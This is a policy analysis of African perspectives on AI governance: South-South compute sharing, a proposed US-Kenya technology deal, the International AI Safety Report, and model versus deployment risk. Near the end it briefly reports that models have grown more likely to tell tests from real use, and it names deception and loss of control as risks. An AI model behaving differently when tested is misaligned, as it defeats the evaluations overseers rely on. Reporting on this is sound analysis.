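Shortly before the India AI Impact Summit, *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) made the case that governments that cannot afford to build AI alone can work together. South-South cooperation is technical and financial cooperation among developing countries. Munga and Lakshmee Sharma, who is also a researcher at Carnegie, looked at two earlier examples to see what had gone wrong.

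Brazil began sharing farming techniques with African countries in the 1970s. Its researchers had learned to grow crops on the Cerrado, a tropical savannah, and helped set up research centers in partner countries. Productivity rose in some regions, but in some cases the techniques degraded soil and strained water supplies. Countries needed their own experts to make the techniques work, and farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that needed less water.

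India's Pan-African e-Network linked Indian universities and hospitals with African institutions for remote teaching and medicine. Its top-down management made it bureaucratic, which led to delays and confusion over roles. Sharma and Munga judge the results moderate. They expect such failures to matter more in AI, because the technology changes quickly and needs constant adjustment.

They make three proposals:

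- Governments should build on existing programs. The people who run India's national AI program, the IndiaAI Mission, could advise the Africa AI Council on how to buy and share computing power.
- They should create "practice spaces" where officials, engineers and researchers solve specific problems together. A temporary working group on computing, for instance, might write shared purchasing guidelines.
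- They should commit their own money first, then pool it for shared infrastructure. Otherwise, outside funding could deepen dependence.

The second proposal is the easiest to start, since a working group needs little money and no new institution. The third depends partly on the Africa AI Fund, which the authors called an emerging way to pool resources. Munga's July article, five months later, shows that African governments could not yet rely on the fund.

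### Sharing computers in India and South Africa

Sharma and Munga's most detailed example is India's public pool of about 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Private companies, chosen through competitive tenders, own and operate the chips. The government pays for access and decides who may use them and at what price. Startups, researchers and universities get subsidies of up to 40 percent, and startups that develop foundation models, general-purpose systems that others can build on, can get 100 percent.

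In return, the government takes a stake of about 2 to 4 percent in the companies it helps. A startup that needs $100,000 of computing power would save $40,000 with a 40 percent subsidy. If the company is worth $5 million, even a 2 percent stake costs its owners $100,000, which is more than they save. If it is worth $500,000, the same stake costs them $10,000. The terms therefore suit young companies with large computing needs.

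Many poorer countries could not copy this program. India has a large budget, many engineers and enough demand to bargain with global suppliers. A small state would have to fund the subsidies from a much smaller budget and might attract few bidders. Sharma and Munga think the useful part is the division of roles, in which private firms own the machines and public money shapes who can use them. A group of African governments could divide roles the same way by buying together.

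South Africa, by contrast, has a publicly owned and funded Centre for High Performance Computing, which serves universities, researchers and public-interest projects. It also gives access to researchers in other countries in the Southern African Development Community, so a country without enough demand to keep a supercomputer busy can use part of one. But South African taxpayers pay for the machine, so South African users may come first when demand is high. The arrangement would be fairer and more dependable if neighboring governments helped pay for it in exchange for guaranteed computing time.

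InkubaLM, a small South African language model, handles tasks such as translation in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and Zulu. It cannot do everything a large commercial model can, but it shows that a country can have some sovereign AI without thousands of GPUs.

### A technology deal between Kenya and the United States

Munga wrote about US-Kenyan technology ties after President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, in *A New Chapter in U.S.-Kenya Relations Links Silicon Valley and Silicon Savannah* (Munga, 2024). In June 2026, four months after the South-South article, she proposed that the two governments sign a Technology Prosperity Deal. These deals are nonbinding agreements through which the Trump administration promotes American AI abroad and coordinates standards and research. The United States had signed four, with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, but none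 with an African country.

Munga chose Kenya because it has a national AI strategy, long-standing ties with Washington and offices of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, and because the two governments had already discussed AI cooperation. Her proposed deal would cover seven areas: infrastructure, regulation, skills and research, links between companies, financing, a regional strategy for East Africa, and travel and exchanges. It could later serve as a model for other African countries.

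Munga wrote mainly for an American audience. China pledged $50 billion to Africa in 2024, including twenty digital infrastructure projects, and she warned that the United States would lose ground if it waited. But in a one-page summary, *A U.S.–Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal*, Munga (2026) advised American officials to "Frame for Nairobi, not Beijing", meaning they should not present the deal as a contest with China, since African governments want partners who help them develop.

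Munga acknowledges that American technology is often too expensive or hard to get in African markets, and that a deal delivers nothing by itself. She wants each government to name the agencies responsible for each area and to set up a joint working group immediately after signing. She also wants to keep the deal separate from other disputes, because a trade quarrel had paused the British one. A nonbinding agreement seems unlikely to ensure that, since the United Kingdom is a far larger trading partner than Kenya and its deal still stalled.

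Dependence is a more basic problem. Munga writes that the deal should build local capabilities without locking Kenya into one supplier's technology. Yet one of the deal's purposes is to export the full range of American AI products, from chips to applications, and the more of these Kenya adopts, the more it would cost to switch suppliers. In May 2026, a month before her article, leaders at the Africa Forward Summit adopted a "third path" on AI to reduce reliance on the world's dominant technology powers, according to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026). Kenya could pursue both aims if its contracts let it move data and software to other suppliers, but those terms would have to be in the binding commercial agreements that follow a deal.

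## African interests in global AI safety, 2025 to 2026

African governments worry mostly about getting too little AI, or getting it only from abroad. International work on AI safety has concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the harm it could cause. Munga works on both problems, advising the International AI Safety Report and writing articles that urge international bodies to address Africa's lack of access to AI and the harms AI has already caused.

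### Who produces the International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international review of AI risks. As host, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

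An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in May 2024. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026.

Both editions cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. They divide the risks into misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as unreliable answers and loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as job losses. They summarize published research and do not recommend policies.

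African influence on the text comes mainly through review. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the African countries named on the panel of government nominees that comments on drafts. None of the 2026 writers is listed with an African institution, but the outside reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda.

### Munga's role as a senior adviser

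The January 2025 and February 2026 editions list Munga as a senior adviser. Her name also appears in two shorter updates published between them, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in October and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) in November. Her biography at Just Security, a law and policy journal, also describes her as an adviser to both annual reports.

Senior advisers, the government nominees, companies and civil society groups comment on a consolidated draft. The writers then decide which comments to use. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any one adviser.

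Carnegie's web page for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026), names Munga and her colleague Scott Singer as the authors, but only Singer belonged to the writing group. The page probably just names the Carnegie staff who took part. The findings are therefore the writing group's, and neither the contributor lists nor Munga's biographies record what she advised.

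### Unequal access, languages and concentration

The first full edition gave more space to the subjects closest to Munga's own research, but the second edition reduced it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already had a section on the AI divide, the unequal spread of AI infrastructure, skills and use between and within countries. The first full edition, which Bengio and others published in January 2025, had separate sections on the divide in AI research and development, on market concentration and on bias.

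They attributed the research divide mainly to the cost of computing power. A top chip cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and training a leading model typically took thousands or tens of thousands of them. At that price, 10,000 chips cost $200 million to $300 million, excluding electricity and staff. Developers in the United States produced 56 percent of the notable general-purpose models of 2023, and three American companies controlled 67 percent of cloud computing. They also warned that if banks and hospitals all rely on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once.

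Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model usually adapt one that others have released. These models learn mostly from English and Western material, so they tend to make more mistakes with the grammar, scripts and tones of other languages. They can also fail when their training data comes from people in different circumstances. In the writers' example, a system meant to support expecting mothers in rural Malawi will not work as expected if its developers trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada.

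*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of living languages have little or no access to AI tools. The share of people left out is smaller, because many of these languages have few speakers.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The contents list has no section on the AI divide, market concentration or bias. The only systemic risks with sections are labor market impacts and risks to human autonomy. Unequal use still appears among the year's main developments. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and in some countries more than half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10 percent did.

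Bengio said the scope was narrowed because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, as it is at the frontier, and because a new scientific panel at the United Nations (UN) would deal with broader concerns. It is not known whether Munga supported the change, but in July 2026 Munga addressed two of the subjects that had lost their sections, the AI divide and the concentration of AI development.

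### What the Broadband Commission did not achieve

Munga set out her views most fully in July 2026, after ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva. The commission brings together forty members from governments, companies and international organizations to find practical ways to build trust in AI and support responsible innovation. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs it. Togo, Nigeria and Namibia each have their digital minister on it, and the AU commissioner in charge of energy and infrastructure is also a member, which gives Africa the largest group of policymakers. The South African phone company MTN is also represented.

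Munga welcomed this membership but asked what the commission could do that other bodies could not. The UN already had a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the new scientific panel and an older ITU forum on digital cooperation, and all three met in Geneva that month with similar agendas.

Munga examined the record of the Broadband Commission, on which ITU modeled the new commission. Over fifteen years, the Broadband Commission made more than seventy policy recommendations and helped start Giga, a project to connect schools to the internet. When it concluded in 2025, it had missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online. Munga concluded that raising issues is not enough to close gaps, and that the new commission must also get governments to act.

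The missed targets are only weak evidence against the Broadband Commission, since nobody knows how many people would be online without it. Munga's lesson also counts against her hopes for the new commission, because she expects it to work by the same means, "convening, examining and advocating". She does not suggest giving it money, powers or deadlines. The new commission could at least ask its members for commitments with deadlines. MTN, Vodafone and Orange, for example, all sell mobile data in Africa and could promise a lower price for data used on health or education services.

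### How wide the AI divide is

Munga lists closing the AI divide first among the five issues she wants the commission to address. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but under 1 percent of its data center capacity. Only 5 percent of the continent's AI talent can get the computing power they need. Munga also points to older gaps in internet access and electricity. About 47 percent of sub-Saharan Africans live without electricity, by the World Bank's estimate.

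*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) traces the divide further back, to schools. An estimated 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a simple text by age ten, which is known as learning poverty. Many universities in these countries have added AI courses but lack powerful computers and specialized teachers.

Munga's remedy is sustained investment in data centers, data, skills and research, but there is little evidence that this works. In the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and the other writers found no evidence that training programs lead poorer countries to produce significant AI models. They did not know whether new computing centers would attract skilled people or stand idle for lack of them. They doubted that even large projects, including Microsoft's $1 billion plan for a data center campus and other AI work in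 Kenya, would do much to narrow the research divide.

If the 5 percent figure is right, 95 percent of African AI specialists have skills but lack adequate computing power, so a shared center would have users from the start and its machines would be less likely to sit idle. That is a good reason to build one for existing researchers before trying to build an industry around it. Those researchers might still not produce models that can compete with American or Chinese ones, which is a much more expensive goal.

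Munga also wants more support for practical AI applications built by young Africans. Her reasons are clearer in *From How Africa Works to How It Will Transform*, a book review for Lawfare in which Munga (2026) argued that digital technology offers Africa a third path to development alongside agriculture and manufacturing, and that AI could help countries overcome old constraints. On that view, slow adoption is a danger, and a safety policy that delays useful AI would harm Africans.

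### Harms that have already appeared

Munga's fifth and last issue is harm. She names three growing kinds: the exploitation of workers who label data for AI companies, state surveillance of government critics, and cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. She also worries about lost jobs and about AI advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it.

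Wider use of AI may also leave power concentrated. African users and firms would depend on the companies and infrastructure that already dominate AI, and on models that leave out their languages.

Munga's article is short and describes no particular cases, but the 2025 edition of the safety report gives some evidence on data workers. It reports that labeling brings work to poorer countries, but often with heavy workloads, erratic schedules and few protections. Some workers must look at graphic material, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The companies that organize the work also move between countries in search of cheaper labor, so a government that raises standards alone may lose the jobs. This makes working conditions a good subject for an international commission.

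African leadership in AI governance gives African governments more influence, but it does not automatically protect people from those governments. In the Lawfare review, Munga wrote that technology can entrench a surveillance state as readily as it can extend a clinic's reach. She cited Rwanda, where the book under review describes software for monitoring citizens. Less than three weeks later, she wrote that Rwandan President Paul Kagame's co-chairing of the commission was an opportunity for Africa. She also asked the commission to tackle surveillance, but did not discuss how a body he helps lead would do so.

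### From scientific findings to practical measures

Munga's main proposal is to connect the commission to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A General Assembly resolution created the panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a yearly report, without prescribing policy. The resolution also encourages UN agencies such as ITU to consider the panel's work when they help countries build capacity. Under Munga's proposal, the commission would start from the panel's list of risks and define practical responses to them.

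This would fill a gap, because neither the panel nor the International AI Safety Report recommends actions to governments. Munga gives no worked example, but one possible case comes from the panel's early findings, which described machine translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides. The commission could respond with a standard procedure for health ministries to have local speakers and clinicians check a translation tool before clinics use it. Munga does not say who would pay the checkers or decide what error rate is acceptable.

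### Model risk and deployment risk

The translation example comes from *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press the same day as Munga's article. Liz Orembo is a researcher at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes model risk (the danger from what an AI system can do) from deployment risk (the harm from how and where people use it).

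Model risks include deception, help with biological weapons and the ability to hack. Orembo's examples of deployment risk include digital identity programs that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, automated welfare systems with no way to appeal, and credit scoring that excludes informal workers. She accepts model risks as legitimate concerns but thinks international efforts measure them while overlooking much of the harm Africans experience.

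A system can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a new place. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a country where most workers have payslips and uses it in a city where most people earn cash. The model treats missing records as a sign of risk, so it turns down market traders who have always repaid their debts. No test for bioweapons or hacking would have revealed this problem.

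Orembo adds that common safety measures depend on other institutions. For example, a transparency report may change nothing unless journalists read it, a regulator can investigate and a court can order a remedy.

Munga lists both kinds of risk without saying which should come first. She sees an opportunity in the number of African policymakers on a global commission, but Orembo argues that representation is not enough, because Africa also needs institutions that produce evidence about safety in African conditions. Orembo's argument is stronger on this point, since commissioners cannot act on an AI system's failure in Hausa or Amharic if nobody has tested for it.

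### A regional safety institute

Several governments have AI safety institutes that test frontier models, often before release and usually through voluntary agreements with the developers. Few of these institutes are in the Global South. Kenya takes part in the international network of institutes, and its Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox for trying out new AI applications under supervision. Orembo thinks both still need more technical capacity.

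Munga doubts that all 54 African countries could build their own AI safety institutes. She proposes a regional one that would work through the African Union, pool scarce experts and build on the AU's existing policies on data and AI. Civil society groups would have a central role, since they often learn of harms long before those harms appear in official reporting systems.

Funding and access to models are obstacles to a new institute. The AU's AI strategy already includes a center to study risks, so the institute would be one more plan that needs funding. Developers might also refuse to give it early access to their most advanced models.

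But testing for deployment risk is easier to begin, because anyone can study a product already on the market. A small team could take several hundred common medical instructions, run them through the translation tools that clinics use, and ask nurses who speak the language to mark dangerous errors. That would cost far less than testing whether a model can help make a weapon, and few foreign institutes have the language skills to do it.

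An African institute would also reduce reliance on flawed foreign tests. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so pre-release tests could miss dangerous abilities.

### Why frontier risks still matter to Africa

Frontier risks deserve a central place in AI safety partly because the worst of them would cross borders. A government can decline to use a credit-scoring system, but it has no such choice about a pandemic that began with an AI-assisted pathogen abroad. Hackers can also attack an African bank from anywhere. Bengio and colleagues noted in November 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened the safeguards on new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models might help someone create biological weapons.

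Orembo's point about weak institutions strengthens this case. A country with few hospital beds and small cybersecurity teams would suffer more than a rich one from a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks. It also has little power over the companies whose models create the danger, so it depends on others to test those models properly.

African developers have another stake in frontier safety because many rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, found that these developers choose models for cost and fit rather than for how advanced they are. The makers of Sunflower, a multilingual model in Uganda, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work they turned to Google's Gemma, whose smaller versions need less computing power and fit on phones. Those versions can also learn speech as well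 as text, which matters where many people cannot read.

The freedom that makes open-weight models useful in Uganda also means that their original developers cannot oversee how people change them or recall the copies. In November 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models, so a dangerous ability in a closed model could soon be available to anyone. If a disaster then led governments to restrict open-weight models, African developers would lose tools they cannot easily replace.

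The two kinds of risk also overlap in practice. The agent incidents on Munga's list depend on both what the agents can do and how well their targets defend themselves. An African institute would therefore need to follow frontier research even if it spent most of its budget on deployment.

It makes sense for the International AI Safety Report to specialize in frontier risks while the UN panel studies wider ones, provided the panel gets enough money and expertise. Extending internet access in Africa does not require cutting work on frontier safety, because testing models costs very little compared with the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance. The two compete mainly for the attention of ministers and diplomats. The competition is hardest on small governments, where the same few officials may have to cover broadband, data protection and every new AI body in Geneva.
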